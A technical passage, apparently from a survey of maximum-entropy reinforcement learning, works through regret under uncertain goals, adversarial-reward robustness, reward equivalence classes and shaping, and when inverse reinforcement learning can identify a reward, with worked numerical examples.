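The gain is small here because p is fairly even. With n options, matching p and choosing uniformly both take n episodes on average, whatever p is. With p = (0.99, 0.01), the square-root rule takes 1.20 episodes instead of 2. The square-root rule works poorly for an agent with only one attempt. With p = (0.64, 0.36), it succeeds 52% of the time, compared with 64% for always choosing the first option.

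Eysenbach and Levine checked the result on ten random bandit problems with five arms. For each problem they drew p from a uniform distribution over all possible beliefs, and the agent observed a noisy version of ½ log p(i) when it pulled arm i. The agent estimated each arm's reward and chose arms with probability proportional to the exponential of the estimate. Its regret converged to the minimum for each problem. This confirms the algebra and shows that noisy observations suffice. However, Eysenbach and Levine had already converted the goal distribution into the right reward, so the experiment doesn't test whether an ordinary task reward would lead to the same policy.

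The result also requires that the agent learn nothing from its failures. An agent that remembers them can try the more likely option first and then the other, which takes 0.64 + 2 × 0.36 = 1.36 episodes on average. Eysenbach and Levine concede that the memoryless assumption is strong, and defend it for settings where failing at one task gives no information about the true task. Their physician example doesn't meet this condition, because a sensible physician wouldn't prescribe a failed treatment again.

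They also suggest that coping with uncertainty may explain why humans and many animals match probabilities, choosing each option about as often as it pays off. The formula only partly supports this idea, because the best policy in the example is closer to uniform than exact matching, which takes 2 episodes.

### Matching a distribution over trajectories

For episodes with several decisions, Eysenbach and Levine write the maximum-entropy objective as a KL divergence between distributions over whole trajectories. Let P(τ) be the product of the initial-state and transition probabilities along τ, and let R(τ) be its total reward. A policy produces τ with probability P(τ) Π_t π(a_t|s_t). The distribution that it tries to match is p_r(τ) = P(τ) exp(R(τ))/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. When one divides the first distribution by the second, P(τ) cancels, so with α = 1 and no discounting

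KL(π(τ) ‖ p_r(τ)) = log Z − E_π Σ_t ( r(s_t,a_t) − log π(a_t|s_t) ).

Z doesn't depend on the policy, so maximising reward plus entropy means minimising this divergence. In the two-step example, the trajectories LL, LR and R have rewards of 2, 0 and 1. Then Z = e² + e⁰ + e¹ = 11.1, and log Z = 2.408, the optimal value at s0. The policy π* produces LL with probability e²/Z = 0.665, which is the product of 0.755 and 0.881. Here π* matches p_r exactly, so the divergence is zero. The sequential KL identity compares π with π*, which is always attainable, whereas p_r may not be.

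When transitions are random, there may be no policy that produces p_r, because the factor exp(R(τ)) makes lucky outcomes more likely and a policy can't change the transition probabilities. The unknown-target problem has the same difficulty. Suppose action A leads to outcome x, and action B leads to y or z with equal probability. If y is a likelier target than z, the square-root rule requires y to occur more often than z, which no policy can achieve. In their lemma for longer episodes, Eysenbach and Levine therefore assume that some policy produces trajectories in proportion to √p. Under this assumption, they conclude that there is a reward r(s,a) whose maximum-entropy policy minimises the regret.

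The assumption can fail even in a deterministic environment. Suppose L and R both lead to the same second state, where the agent chooses between L and R again, and the target is LL or RR with equal probability. A policy that sees only the current state can't match its second choice to its first. At best it produces each target a quarter of the time, so it needs four episodes on average to hit the target, compared with two for an agent that remembers its first choice within the episode.

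Even when the assumption holds, ½ log p may be the wrong reward. The proof ignores the randomness of the transitions when it equates the maximum-entropy objective for this reward with a KL divergence from a distribution proportional to √p. In the example with outcomes x, y and z, suppose each is the target with probability 1/3. To produce all three equally often, the agent must choose B two thirds of the time, which gives a regret of 3. But ½ log p is the same for every outcome, so the maximum-entropy agent chooses B half the time and has a regret of 3.33. Adding log 2 to the reward for B corrects the error.

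The lemma's conclusion still holds, because any policy that gives every action positive probability is the maximum-entropy optimum for the reward log π(a|s). But this is also true of policies with high regret, and a designer can only write down log π after finding π. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that their proof isn't constructive. They answer that maximum-entropy training minimises regret for some distribution of goals, even if nobody knows which, and that this might explain its good performance. In the two-step example, squaring the trajectory probabilities and normalising them recovers that distribution. The policy π* is ideal for someone who believes that the target is LL with probability 87%, R with 12% and LR with 2%. Nothing ensures that this belief resembles the designer's actual uncertainty.

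Their more concrete case is goal-reaching, where the agent receives its whole reward at the end, based only on the last state and action. The reward ½ log p, with p evaluated at the endpoint, suits a task in which the agent must follow one particular trajectory. If any route to the goal counts as success, the policy is biased toward goals with more routes. Suppose a deterministic environment has two equally likely goals, one with a single route and the other with nine routes of the same length. The maximum-entropy agent takes all ten routes equally often, so it goes to the second goal 90% of the time. It needs 5.6 episodes on average to reach the correct goal, while an agent that visits both goals equally often needs 2.

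### An opponent who sets the reward

Eysenbach and Levine's other result replaces the unknown goal with an opponent who changes the reward after seeing the policy. The opponent chooses a distribution q(a|s) over actions in each state, and the agent receives r(s,a) − log q(a|s). For a single state, the expected value of the added term is

E_π[ −log q(a|s) ] = H(π(·|s)) + KL(π(·|s) ‖ q(·|s)).

The KL term vanishes when q = π, so the lowest value that the opponent can force is the policy's entropy. Applying this at every state gives

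min_q E_π Σ_t ( r(s_t,a_t) − log q(a_t|s_t) ) = E_π Σ_t ( r(s_t,a_t) + H(π(·|s_t)) ).

The right-hand side is the maximum-entropy objective, so its optimal policy earns the highest worst-case reward in this game.

The idea comes from statistics. *Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) analyses a game in which Nature chooses the distribution of an outcome and a decision maker announces a forecast q, then loses −log q(x) if x occurs. Under suitable conditions, the maximum-entropy distribution is both Nature's best choice and the forecast with the smallest worst-case loss. In Eysenbach and Levine's version, the opponent is the forecaster. It gives the agent −log q(a|s) for each action, and minimises this amount on average by predicting the agent's behaviour exactly.

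The paper's example is a bandit with rewards of 2 and 1. The maximum-entropy policy chooses the first arm with probability 0.731. The opponent responds by setting q equal to the policy, which raises both rewards to 2.313. The agent gains nothing by switching arms, so it is willing to randomise. If it always chose the first arm, the opponent would predict this with certainty and limit its reward to 2.

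The same thing happens in longer problems. Since A* = log π* at α = 1, the opponent's reward r − log π* adds each action's optimal-advantage regret back to its reward. In the two-step example, the rewards at s0 become 0.281 for L and 2.408 for R, and both rewards at s1 become 2.127, so every policy collects a total of 2.408.

Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, extend the duality to any objective that is concave in the frequencies of states and actions, including some imitation-learning objectives. They emphasise that the regularised policy is an ordinary optimal policy for the worst-case reward. This is a weak property because, under a condition that entropy regularisation satisfies, every policy is optimal for that reward. They show that the reward then has the form V(s) − γE[V(s')] for some function V, so its discounted sum telescopes to V(s0)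 whatever the agent does. The regularised policy stands out for its performance when the opponent can respond.

### Which reward changes the policy withstands

In Eysenbach and Levine's game, every reward in the opponent's set is at least as high as the original, because q is at most 1 and −log q is therefore never negative. In the bandit example, the policy earns an expected reward of at least 2.313 for every reward in the set, but only 1.731 on the original. Eysenbach and Levine state in a later paper, *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021), that the method is not robust with respect to the reward it trains on.

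Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, remove this oddity by using the KL-regularised objective. The opponent may subtract an amount Δ(s,a) from the reward as long as

Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(Δ(s,a)/α) ≤ 1 in every state.

The original reward, with Δ = 0, satisfies the condition. If the opponent lowers the reward for some actions, it must raise it for others. Its best response to a policy is Δ = α log(π/π_ref). For the optimal policy, this equals the KL-regularised advantage. With rewards of 2 and 1, a uniform reference policy and α = 1, the opponent lowers the first reward by 0.380 and raises the second by 0.620, so both become 1.620. The optimal policy is the same as with plain entropy, but its guarantee of 1.620 now also covers the original reward.

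The choice between entropy and KL also affects what the theory implies about temperature. Eysenbach and Levine's 2019 analysis gives a smaller set of rewards at higher temperatures, which would suggest that more entropy makes the policy less robust. Brekelmans and colleagues find the opposite with a fixed reference policy. If there are n actions and the reference is uniform, the condition keeps every reduction in reward below α log n, so a higher temperature protects against larger reductions. However, the guaranteed reward is lower at higher temperatures. In the bandit example, it is 1.93 at α = 0.1, 1.62 at α = 1 and 1.51 at α = 10.

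A maximum-entropy policy's guarantee doesn't cover a fall in the reward for all actions at once, whatever the temperature. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add a budget ε that permits such falls and lowers the guarantee by ε. For a single decision, this doesn't change the best policy. They also show that a policy-entropy bonus protects against an opponent who acts on local information about each state, while a bonus for the entropy of the states visited protects against one who exploits where the agent goes overall. Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021), in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, instead start from a chosen set of reward changes and derive the regulariser from it.

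The experiments on reward changes are less informative than the proofs. Eysenbach and Levine (2021) trained agents on four simulated control tasks and scored them on the worst-case reward r − log π. Standard and maximum-entropy agents both did well on the original reward, but only the maximum-entropy agents did well on the worst-case reward. But the average of −log π over an agent's own actions is its entropy, so this score favours agents whose training rewarded entropy.

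Their tests with altered environments are more independent. When they moved the hole in a peg-insertion task by 1.5 or 2 cm in the worst direction, only the maximum-entropy agent still succeeded. The accompanying theorem gives a lower bound on performance under changed transitions, but it requires training on a more pessimistic reward. Ashlag and colleagues prove that no regulariser that depends only on the policy and the original transitions can exactly reproduce the worst case over a set of changed transitions. They also found that agents with a policy-entropy bonus tend to randomise around a single path, so an obstacle on the main route can make them fail.

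A designer who starts with a set of possible rewards still has to find a suitable reward for maximum-entropy training. Eysenbach and Levine (2019) propose searching for the reward whose trained policy has the highest worst-case return over the set. On ten five-armed bandit problems with five possible rewards each, their method achieved 91% of the best attainable worst-case reward on average. Training on the lowest possible reward for each arm achieved 56%, and choosing arms uniformly at random achieved 60%.

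Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the usual reward sets contain many rewards that rank all policies identically, because they differ only by a term that shifts every policy's return by the same amount. An opponent that searches such a set with noisy estimates can waste effort switching between equivalent rewards. Liu and colleagues keep one reward from each equivalent group and prove that every policy's worst-case return stays the same. The proof requires the shift to be zero, so they fix the added term's value at the start state. Otherwise, the choice of reward from each group could change the best policy, just as subtracting 10 from the rich case and 1 from the poor case changes the choice between A and B. They report higher returns and faster learning than with earlier robust methods.

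### Worst-case regret is a different problem

The opponent's game concerns worst-case reward, and its solution doesn't carry over to regret. Both versions of the game let the opponent raise the reward for one action without limit. An opponent trying to minimize the agent's reward has no reason to do this. But an opponent trying to maximize regret can choose any action that the policy takes less than 100% of the time and raise its reward until the regret is as large as it likes. With two or more actions, there is always such an action, so every policy has infinite worst-case regret over the same set of rewards for which the maximum-entropy policy has the best worst-case reward.

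The square-root rule concerns regret averaged over targets drawn from p, not regret for the worst target. To minimise the expected number of episodes for the least favourable target, the agent would ignore p and, where the environment allows, produce every possible target equally often. A maximum-entropy agent can also reproduce the minimax-regret policy for A and B, which picks A 80% of the time, if the reward for A exceeds the reward for B by log 4 ≈ 1.39. Neither of the original reward functions has this gap, and the designer has to solve the minimax-regret problem first to find it.

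## Which reward functions share the same maximum-entropy policy?

Any policy π that gives every action positive probability is the maximum-entropy optimum for the reward α log π(a|s) and for infinitely many other rewards. These rewards form the policy's reward equivalence class, which is defined for an environment with fixed transition probabilities and a fixed discount factor. The soft Bellman equations show what the rewards in the class have in common.

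### The form of the class

Suppose that a reward r has the optimal policy π*. Then α log π*(a|s) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s), and Q*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γE[V*(s')]. Eliminating Q* gives

r(s,a) = α log π*(a|s) + V*(s) − γE[V*(s')].

The converse also holds. Take any function β of the state and define

r(s,a) = α log π*(a|s) + β(s) − γE[β(s')].

To check that π* is optimal for this reward, try β as the value function. The Q-values are then r(s,a) + γE[β(s')] = α log π*(a|s) + β(s), and the soft Bellman equation returns

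α log Σ_a exp( (α log π*(a|s) + β(s))/α ) = β(s) + α log Σ_a π*(a|s) = β(s),

because the probabilities add up to 1. The equations have only one solution when γ < 1, so β is the soft value function of the reward it defines, and the softmax of the Q-values is π*. For the KL-regularised objective, the same argument works with log(π*/π_ref) in place of log π*.

The table gives three members of the class in the two-step example, where the value after an episode ends is zero. The second member is log π*, with β = 0.

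| Reward | β(s0) | β(s1) | L at s0 | R at s0 | L at s1 | R at s1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2.408 | 2.127 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| log π* | 0 | 0 | −0.281 | −1.408 | −0.127 | −2.127 |
| β(s1) raised by 1 | 2.408 | 3.127 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

All three lead the agent to play L with probability 0.755 at s0 and 0.881 at s1.

Cao and colleagues proved the result in 2021 for finite sets of states and actions. In 2025, Cho and colleagues stated the same formula and presented it as an improvement on the lemma behind direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains language models on preferences without a separate reward model. They say the DPO lemma establishes only a surjection from rewards to optimal policies, meaning that every policy is optimal for at least one reward, whereas their own result establishes a bijection, or one-to-one correspondence.

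For a given π*, α and environment, functions β correspond one-to-one with rewards in the class, because each β defines one reward and each reward has only one soft value function. The map from rewards to policies is still many-to-one, as the table shows, so it is not a bijection. In an appendix, Cho and colleagues also write the class as α log π* + β(s), leaving out the term −γE[β(s')], which their lemma includes. A reward without that term generally has a different optimal policy, because the agent will seek out states where β is high.

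The result also holds beyond finite problems with an unlimited horizon. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) uses a version for tasks with a fixed number of steps and a reward that can change from step to step. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. In that setting, the policy also leaves the reward undetermined on events that have zero probability under optimal behaviour. For example, if a robot can choose any torque in a range, changing the reward for one exact torque doesn't change the policy.

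### How much freedom is left

A reward function assigns a number to each state–action pair, so it has |S||A| entries. The policy has only |S|(|A| − 1) independent entries, because its probabilities in each state sum to one. As Cao and colleagues point out, the difference is |S|, the number of values needed to specify β. With 100 states and four actions, the policy fixes 300 of the reward's 400 dimensions and leaves 100 free. In the example, it fixes two of the four dimensions.

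If the reward can change over time, each step has its own β, which raises the number of free parameters to T|S| for T steps. The conditions for membership in this class are linear in the reward and β, so Shehab and colleagues can efficiently search it for the reward that changes least often. Every reward in the class fits the policy equally well, so choosing this one relies on a prior belief that real rewards seldom change.

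Adding a constant c to every reward is an example of this freedom. It raises β by c/(1 − γ) everywhere, which leaves the policy unchanged in a task that never ends. When episodes can end early, adding a positive constant at each decision favours longer episodes. In the example, adding 1 to all four rewards raises the probability of L at s0 from 0.755 to 0.893, because L leads to a second decision, where the constant is added again.

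### Potential-based shaping

The term β(s) − γE[β(s')] is older than these results. In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s', where Φ is any function of the state, leaves the ordinary optimal policies unchanged, whatever the transition probabilities. This is called potential-based shaping. Setting Φ = −β and averaging over next states gives β(s) − γE[β(s')].

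Like Husain and colleagues' worst-case rewards, the added rewards telescope, so every policy gains the same amount, β(s_0), from a given starting state s_0. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* equivalently describes shaping terms as the rewards for which no action has an ordinary advantage over another, whichever policy the agent follows.

Ng, Harada and Russell's theorem shows that shaping preserves the optimal policy. In ordinary reinforcement learning, many other changes to the reward also preserve it in a particular environment. With entropy regularisation, however, Cao and colleagues' theorem implies that two rewards r(s,a) have the same maximum-entropy policy in a given environment only if they differ by a shaping term.

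### Why an ordinary optimal policy reveals less

A maximum-entropy policy shows by how much one action beats another, while an ordinary optimal policy shows only which action wins. In the example, the ordinary policy that always plays L implies two inequalities:

r(s1,L) > r(s1,R) and r(s0,L) + r(s1,L) > r(s0,R).

The maximum-entropy policy replaces them with two equations:

r(s1,L) − r(s1,R) = 2 and r(s0,L) + V*(s1) − r(s0,R) = 1.127.

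Skalse and colleagues describe which rewards share the same optimal actions in the ordinary case. The states can have any values, provided that every optimal action attains its state's value exactly and every other action falls short by any positive amount. This result assumes that the observed policy takes every optimal action some of the time. If the agent may break ties in any way, a constant reward explains any behaviour. Skalse and colleagues also show that a Boltzmann-rational policy, which applies the softmax to hard values, leaves as much freedom in the reward as a maximum-entropy policy, because its probabilities also depend on the size of the gaps between action values.

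Doubling every reward doubles every policy's return, so an ordinary agent behaves as before. But a maximum-entropy agent with the same α chooses less randomly, because the rewards now count for more relative to the entropy bonus. In the example, the probability of L rises from 0.755 to 0.883 at s0 and from 0.881 to 0.982 at s1. Doubling α as well would restore the original policy.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards rank all policies by ordinary return in the same order exactly when they differ only by some combination of shaping, positive rescaling and changes that leave the expected reward of each action the same. Rewards that share a maximum-entropy policy therefore agree on this ranking, so an engineer who wants a policy that maximises reward in the same environment can use any of them.

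### When the environment changes

Rewards in the class are interchangeable only while the environment stays the same. Suppose the designers change the example so that L at s0 ends the task immediately. Under the true reward, L now earns 0 and R earns 1, with no further reward after either action, so the agent plays L with probability 1/(1 + e) = 0.269. Under log π*, L earns a reward of −0.281 and R earns −1.408, so the probability of L is still 0.755. Under the third reward in the table, it is 0.119.

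For a general member of the class, the log-odds of L over R at s0 after the change are 1.127 − β(s1). Since β(s1) can be any number, for any probability between 0 and 1 there is a member under which the agent plays L with that probability. An observer who knew the original policy exactly would therefore know nothing about how often the agent will now play L. The observer could work out β(s1) by watching the agent in the new environment, which is why Cao and colleagues can recover more of the reward from two environments than from one.

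With the reward log π*, the soft value function is zero for all transition probabilities and discount factors, so the optimal policy is always π* and the predicted behaviour never changes. Cao and colleagues connect this problem to the economist Robert Lucas's warning that people's decision rules change when their circumstances do. Forecasting behaviour in a changed environment therefore requires the rewards behind the old rule, not just any reward that reproduces it.

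This is consistent with Ng, Harada and Russell's proof that shaping is safe under any transition probabilities, because their shaping term depends on the state the agent actually reaches. If L leads to the end of the task instead of s1, the shaped reward for L changes from −0.281 to −2.408, and the agent plays L with the correct probability, 0.269. A table of rewards r(s,a) has already averaged over the old next states, so its reward for L stays at −0.281. Even if an analyst lets the reward depend on the next state, the data don't identify it, because the observed agent never moved from s0 to the end by playing L, and any reward for that transition fits its behaviour.

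Skalse and Abate turn this into a general negative result. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, tied to the worst-case regret of optimising one instead of the other. If the transition probabilities change in even one state, the class of rewards that fit the original policy spans the maximum distance in the new environment. The same is true if the discount factor changes, provided the agent's actions affect which state comes next.

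Slight changes can matter this much because β has no upper limit. Suppose that L at s0 still leads to s1 99% of the time and ends the task otherwise. The log-odds of L become 1.127 − 0.01β(s1), which lowers its probability from 0.755 to 0.751 under the true reward. Under a member with β(s1) = 1,000, the agent chooses L about once in 7,000 times. That member gives a reward of about 1,000 for either action at s1 and a correspondingly large penalty for L relative to R at s0. An analyst who knows that the true rewards are modest can rule out such a member, and small changes in the environment then have small effects. Skalse and Abate's theorem concerns the worst case over all possible rewards, so it doesn't show that a transferred reward will usually fail.

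### Why regret cannot fix the reward

Optimal-advantage regret and behaviour-policy regret are both the same for every reward function in the class. The shaping term adds β(s) to V*(s), Q*(s,a) and Q^μ(s,a), so it cancels in the difference between V*(s) and either Q-value. The resulting expressions don't contain β: the optimal-advantage regret of an action is −α log π*(a|s), and behaviour-policy regret adds α times the sequential KL divergence of μ from π*.

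The reward log π* confirms this. Under this reward, the soft value is zero at both states and Q*(s0,L) = −0.281, so the optimal-advantage regret of L at s0 is 0.281, the same as under the true reward. If μ always plays R at s1, then Q^μ(s0,L) = −0.281 − 2.127 = −2.408, and the behaviour-policy regret is again 2.408. Hard regret is invariant too, because shaping also adds β(s) to hard values. Under all three rewards in the table, R has a hard regret of 1 at s0 and 2 at s1.

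Knowing the regret of every action is enough to recover the policy. With optimal-advantage regret and a known α, the probability of an action is exp(−regret/α). Behaviour-policy regret also requires μ, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Since regret is the same throughout the class, one can calculate it for the member α log π*, whose value function is zero. For that member, Q^μ is simply the negated regret, and the Bellman equation for μ gives

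α log π*(a|s) = −Reg(s,a) + γE[ Σ_a' μ(a'|s')( Reg(s',a') + α log μ(a'|s') ) ].

If μ is uniform at s1, the right-hand side for L at s0 is −0.715 + 1.127 − 0.693 = −0.281, which is log 0.755.

Cho and colleagues present the invariance as an advantage, because a learner that works with regret never has to choose β. That is true if the goal is a policy for the same environment, but the invariance is a limitation for anyone who wants the reward itself. Even exact regrets for all four actions in the example would not determine whether the reward for L at s1 is 2, 3 or −0.127, or therefore how the agent would respond if L at s0 no longer led to s1.

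## Can the reward be recovered from demonstrations?

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell recognised in their 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning the main obstacle to recovering a reward from an expert's demonstrations. If the expert is an ordinary reward-maximiser, a constant reward explains anything it does, because such a reward makes every policy optimal. According to Cao and colleagues, Ng and Russell therefore picked, from the rewards that fit, the one that best separates the expert's policy from the alternatives. This rule gives a definite answer, but nothing in the data shows that the expert's real reward has that property.

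A maximum-entropy expert reveals more, because the frequencies of any two actions a and b show the difference between their soft Q-values:

α log( π*(a|s)/π*(b|s) ) = Q*(s,a) − Q*(s,b).

The demonstrated action frequencies are enough to reject a constant reward in most cases. In a task that never ends and offers the same actions in every state, a constant reward would make all actions equally frequent. But the frequencies don't separate the immediate reward from the value of what follows, so the shaping function β(s) remains undetermined. Determining it requires either more varied observations or assumptions about the reward.

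### A second environment or discount factor

The two-step example shows how a change of environment helps. The log-odds of L over R at s0 are 1.127 in the original version and −1 in the changed version, where L ends the task immediately. With α = 1, this means that

r(s0,L) + V*(s1) − r(s0,R) = 1.127,

r(s0,L) − r(s0,R) = −1.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives V*(s1) = 2.127. Both actions at s1 end the episode, so their rewards are r(s1,L) = 2.127 + log 0.881 = 2 and r(s1,R) = 2.127 + log 0.119 = 0, which are the true values.

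At s0, the observer learns that the reward for R is 1 higher than the reward for L, but not what either reward is. Adding 10 to both rewards would not change the agent's behaviour, because it passes through s0 exactly once in either environment. The constant would matter only if the designers let the agent return to s0 or avoid it.

A change in the agent's discount factor works too. If γ falls from 1 to 0.5 in the original environment, the probability of L at s0 falls from 0.755 to 0.516, and the log-odds fall by about 1.06. This drop is half of V*(s1), so the observer again finds that V*(s1) is 2.127.

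Cao and colleagues prove the general result for tasks that never end. Suppose that two experts have the same reward but different transition probabilities or discount factors. Writing the reward in terms of each expert's policy and soft value function, and subtracting, eliminates the reward:

α log( π₁(a|s)/π₂(a|s) ) = V₂(s) − V₁(s) + γ₁E₁[V₁(s')] − γ₂E₂[V₂(s')].

There is one equation for each state and action, so |S||A| equations constrain 2|S| unknown values. The equations can never determine the values completely, because adding a constant to the reward shifts V₁ and V₂ without affecting either policy. If this shift is the only remaining ambiguity, the observer can recover the values, and hence the reward, up to a constant. Cao and colleagues call such a pair of environments "value-distinguishing".

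Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this condition into a test. They collect the coefficients of the unknown values in a matrix with one row for each state–action pair. The demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant if and only if the rank of the matrix (the number of independent equations) is 2|S| − 1 with two experts, or 3|S| − 1 with three. The matrix contains only transition probabilities and discount factors, so an analyst can run the test before collecting any demonstrations.

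The first trials of the test used randomly generated environments with 18 states and five actions. The rank was 35, as required, in all 100 draws. A 100-cell grid also passed when the experts faced different amounts of random movement (noise levels of 0.4 and 0.2), and the recovered reward matched the true one up to a constant. The same grid passed when only the discount factor differed.

When the experts share an environment and differ only in discount factor, the condition can be stated by assigning a number to each state. If, in every state, all available actions lead to the same expected number at the next step, the numbers cannot be inferred from the experts' choices. Two discount factors are enough exactly when the only assignments with this property give every state the same number.

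In practice, the requirement that the experts share a reward may be the hardest to meet. Two people who work in different places often want different things. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one expert whose environment changes over time, as it does in finance. The experts must also have the same temperature, or the analyst must know both temperatures. Suppose the agent in the changed version of the example has α = 2, but the analyst believes α = 1. That agent's log-odds become −0.5 instead of −1, and the analyst infers rewards of 1.5 and −0.5 at s1 instead of 2 and 0.

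### What extra environments cannot show

Some parts of a reward cannot be recovered, however many experts the analyst observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an exogenous variable, such as the weather or the stock market, which evolves independently of the agent's actions and the rest of the state. Adding any function of the weather to the reward changes the return of every policy by the same amount. In any town, a shopkeeper who enjoys sunny days will therefore stock the same goods as one who doesn't.

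This kind of ambiguity may not matter to someone who only wants to predict behaviour. Rolland and colleagues show that a reward that fits two experts will also produce the optimal policy in a third environment exactly when watching a third expert there would add no further information about the reward. They check this condition by comparing the ranks of two matrices. In a grid world with wind, four experts who faced different wind patterns were enough to predict optimal behaviour under a new pattern, although the reward remained unidentified. They conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on the number of wind directions.

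They found the same result in a standard economic model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. With 400 states and two experts, identifying the reward required a matrix of rank 799, but the rank was only 552, so the reward could not be identified. The two experts faced productivity shocks with standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04, and any reward that fitted both experts also gave the optimal policy when the standard deviation was 0.6.

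These results are consistent with Skalse and Abate's proof that a reward learned in one environment can fail badly after any change in the transition probabilities. That proof concerns demonstrations from a single environment, whereas Rolland and colleagues use several and check whether optimal behaviour in the new environment depends on anything about the reward that the experts' behaviour doesn't determine.

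An analyst may also be able to choose the environments. Cao and colleagues cite 2016 work by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh in which a state-only reward can be identified up to a constant and a scale factor by choosing suitable environments, even if the expert is an ordinary reward-maximiser. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to entropy-regularised experts. Its algorithm selects the dynamics under which to observe the expert and assumes the reward is linear in unknown parameters.

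### Restricting the reward

If only one environment is available, the analyst can narrow down the reward by assuming something about its form. One common assumption is that the reward depends on the state but not on the action. Suppose that, in some state, action a leads to x and action b leads to y. Both actions earn the same immediate reward, so it cancels when the analyst compares them:

α log( π*(a|s)/π*(b|s) ) = γ( V*(x) − V*(y) ).

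The expert's choices thus show how much better it is to be in x than in y. Cao and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach either in one step from the same state by choosing different actions. A chain of links lets the analyst compare states that don't share a predecessor. With deterministic transitions, the demonstrations determine a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when such chains connect all the states. With random transitions, they also determine it up to a constant if each state has as many actions with linearly independent transition probabilities as possible next states.

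In 2018, Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine gave a similar result. Cao and colleagues object that it leaves the role of the actions unclear and is false on some readings. For example, an agent with only one available action may move at random between all the states, but we can learn nothing about the reward from its behaviour. Rolland and colleagues point out that the exact condition for recovering a state-only reward is the same as the one for two discount factors. In both cases, it depends on whether the agent's actions lead to sufficiently different futures.

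Demonstrations can refute the state-only assumption. In the two-step example, both actions at s1 end the episode, so a state-only reward would make the agent choose them equally often. The agent chooses L 88% of the time, which rules out a state-only reward. When no state-only reward fits, Cao and colleagues suggest using the value function that comes closest to satisfying the equations, which keeps the reward's dependence on actions small.

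A deadline can also identify the reward if the reward stays the same over time. Suppose an agent can stay in x or move to y. If it earns nothing after the deadline, its odds of moving with one step left depend only on the immediate rewards. With two steps left, the odds also depend on the difference in value between being in y and being in x for the final step. The change in the log-odds gives this difference, much as a second environment would. Kuno Kim, Stefano Ermon and colleagues published this kind of result for deterministic environments in 2021, and Cao and colleagues extended it to random transitions and any known final reward.

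The horizon must be long enough for the agent to take sufficiently varied paths. In a deterministic environment where the agent can stay put at the start and can reach every state within d steps, a horizon of d + 1 steps is enough. If the agent can't stay put, a long enough horizon still exists when two routes return to the start and their lengths have no common factor greater than 1. Cao and colleagues show, for example, that seven steps are enough in an environment with three states and loops of two and three steps.

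The reward cannot be identified if the agent must rotate through groups of states in a fixed order. One can then add c to every reward in one group and subtract c/γ from every reward in the next, and the two changes cancel whatever the agent does. Identification also needs more data than in a task that never ends, because the policy changes at every step and the analyst has to estimate it from many episodes rather than one long recording.

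A third approach describes the reward with a few features. In the investment model, Rolland and colleagues assume that the firm's reward is a weighted sum of its sales, its capital after depreciation and its investment. The two experts' behavior then determines all three weights. It also determines the additive constant, because no weighted sum of these features is constant. This only works if the analyst has chosen the right features.

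Shehab and colleagues let the reward change over time and search for the explanation that needs the fewest features, rather than choosing the features in advance. Finding it exactly is computationally hard, so they minimise a convex substitute. They also search for a reward that changes as rarely as possible, starting at the final step and working backwards, extending each interval for as long as a single reward can explain the policy. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of changes, but not that only one reward achieves it.

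To test whether the learned rewards transfer, they learned them in an open 5 × 5 grid and used them to plan in grids with barriers or "sticky" cells. They scored each policy by the log-likelihood it gave to trajectories from an agent with the true reward. In the grid with barriers, the policy trained on the true reward scored −1.250, and the one trained on their learned reward scored −1.252. Two earlier methods scored −1.324 and −1.355, both worse than reusing the policy from the open grid, which scored −1.285. With sticky cells, the policy trained on their learned reward scored −1.244, compared with −1.222 for the one trained on the true reward. These results are encouraging, but the true reward in this test was a combination of two features, so it fitted their assumption exactly.

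### The econometric version

Economists reached similar conclusions earlier through dynamic discrete choice models, in which agents respond to private random shocks. Kang reports that Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that two reward functions with the same choice probabilities, transition probabilities and discount factor can differ only by a shaping term. Economists usually resolve the ambiguity by fixing the reward of one reference action. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) traces the choice of zero for this reward to John Rust's 1987 model of when to replace an engine.

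The method is easiest to see by solving the equation for log π* for the value function. If a₀ is the reference action and the analyst knows its reward in every state, then

V*(s) = r(s,a₀) − α log π*(a₀|s) + γE[V*(s') | s,a₀].

When γ < 1, this equation has only one solution, and every other reward follows from it. The analyst must know the discount factor γ, which appears in the equation, and the distribution of the shocks, because the logarithm comes from the Gumbel distribution. For example, a choice probability of 0.881 corresponds to a gap of 1.10 standard deviations of the difference between the two actions' shocks if the shocks are Gumbel, but 1.18 if they are normal.

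*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* generalises this approach to any known weighted average of the rewards in each state. For example, the analyst can assume that the rewards in each state average zero. None of these assumptions can be tested with the data, and they lead to different forecasts in the two-step example. The last column gives the predicted probability of choosing L at s0 if doing so ends the task.

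| Assumption | L at s0 | R at s0 | L at s1 | R at s1 | Forecast for L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.269 |
| R always pays 0 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.269 |
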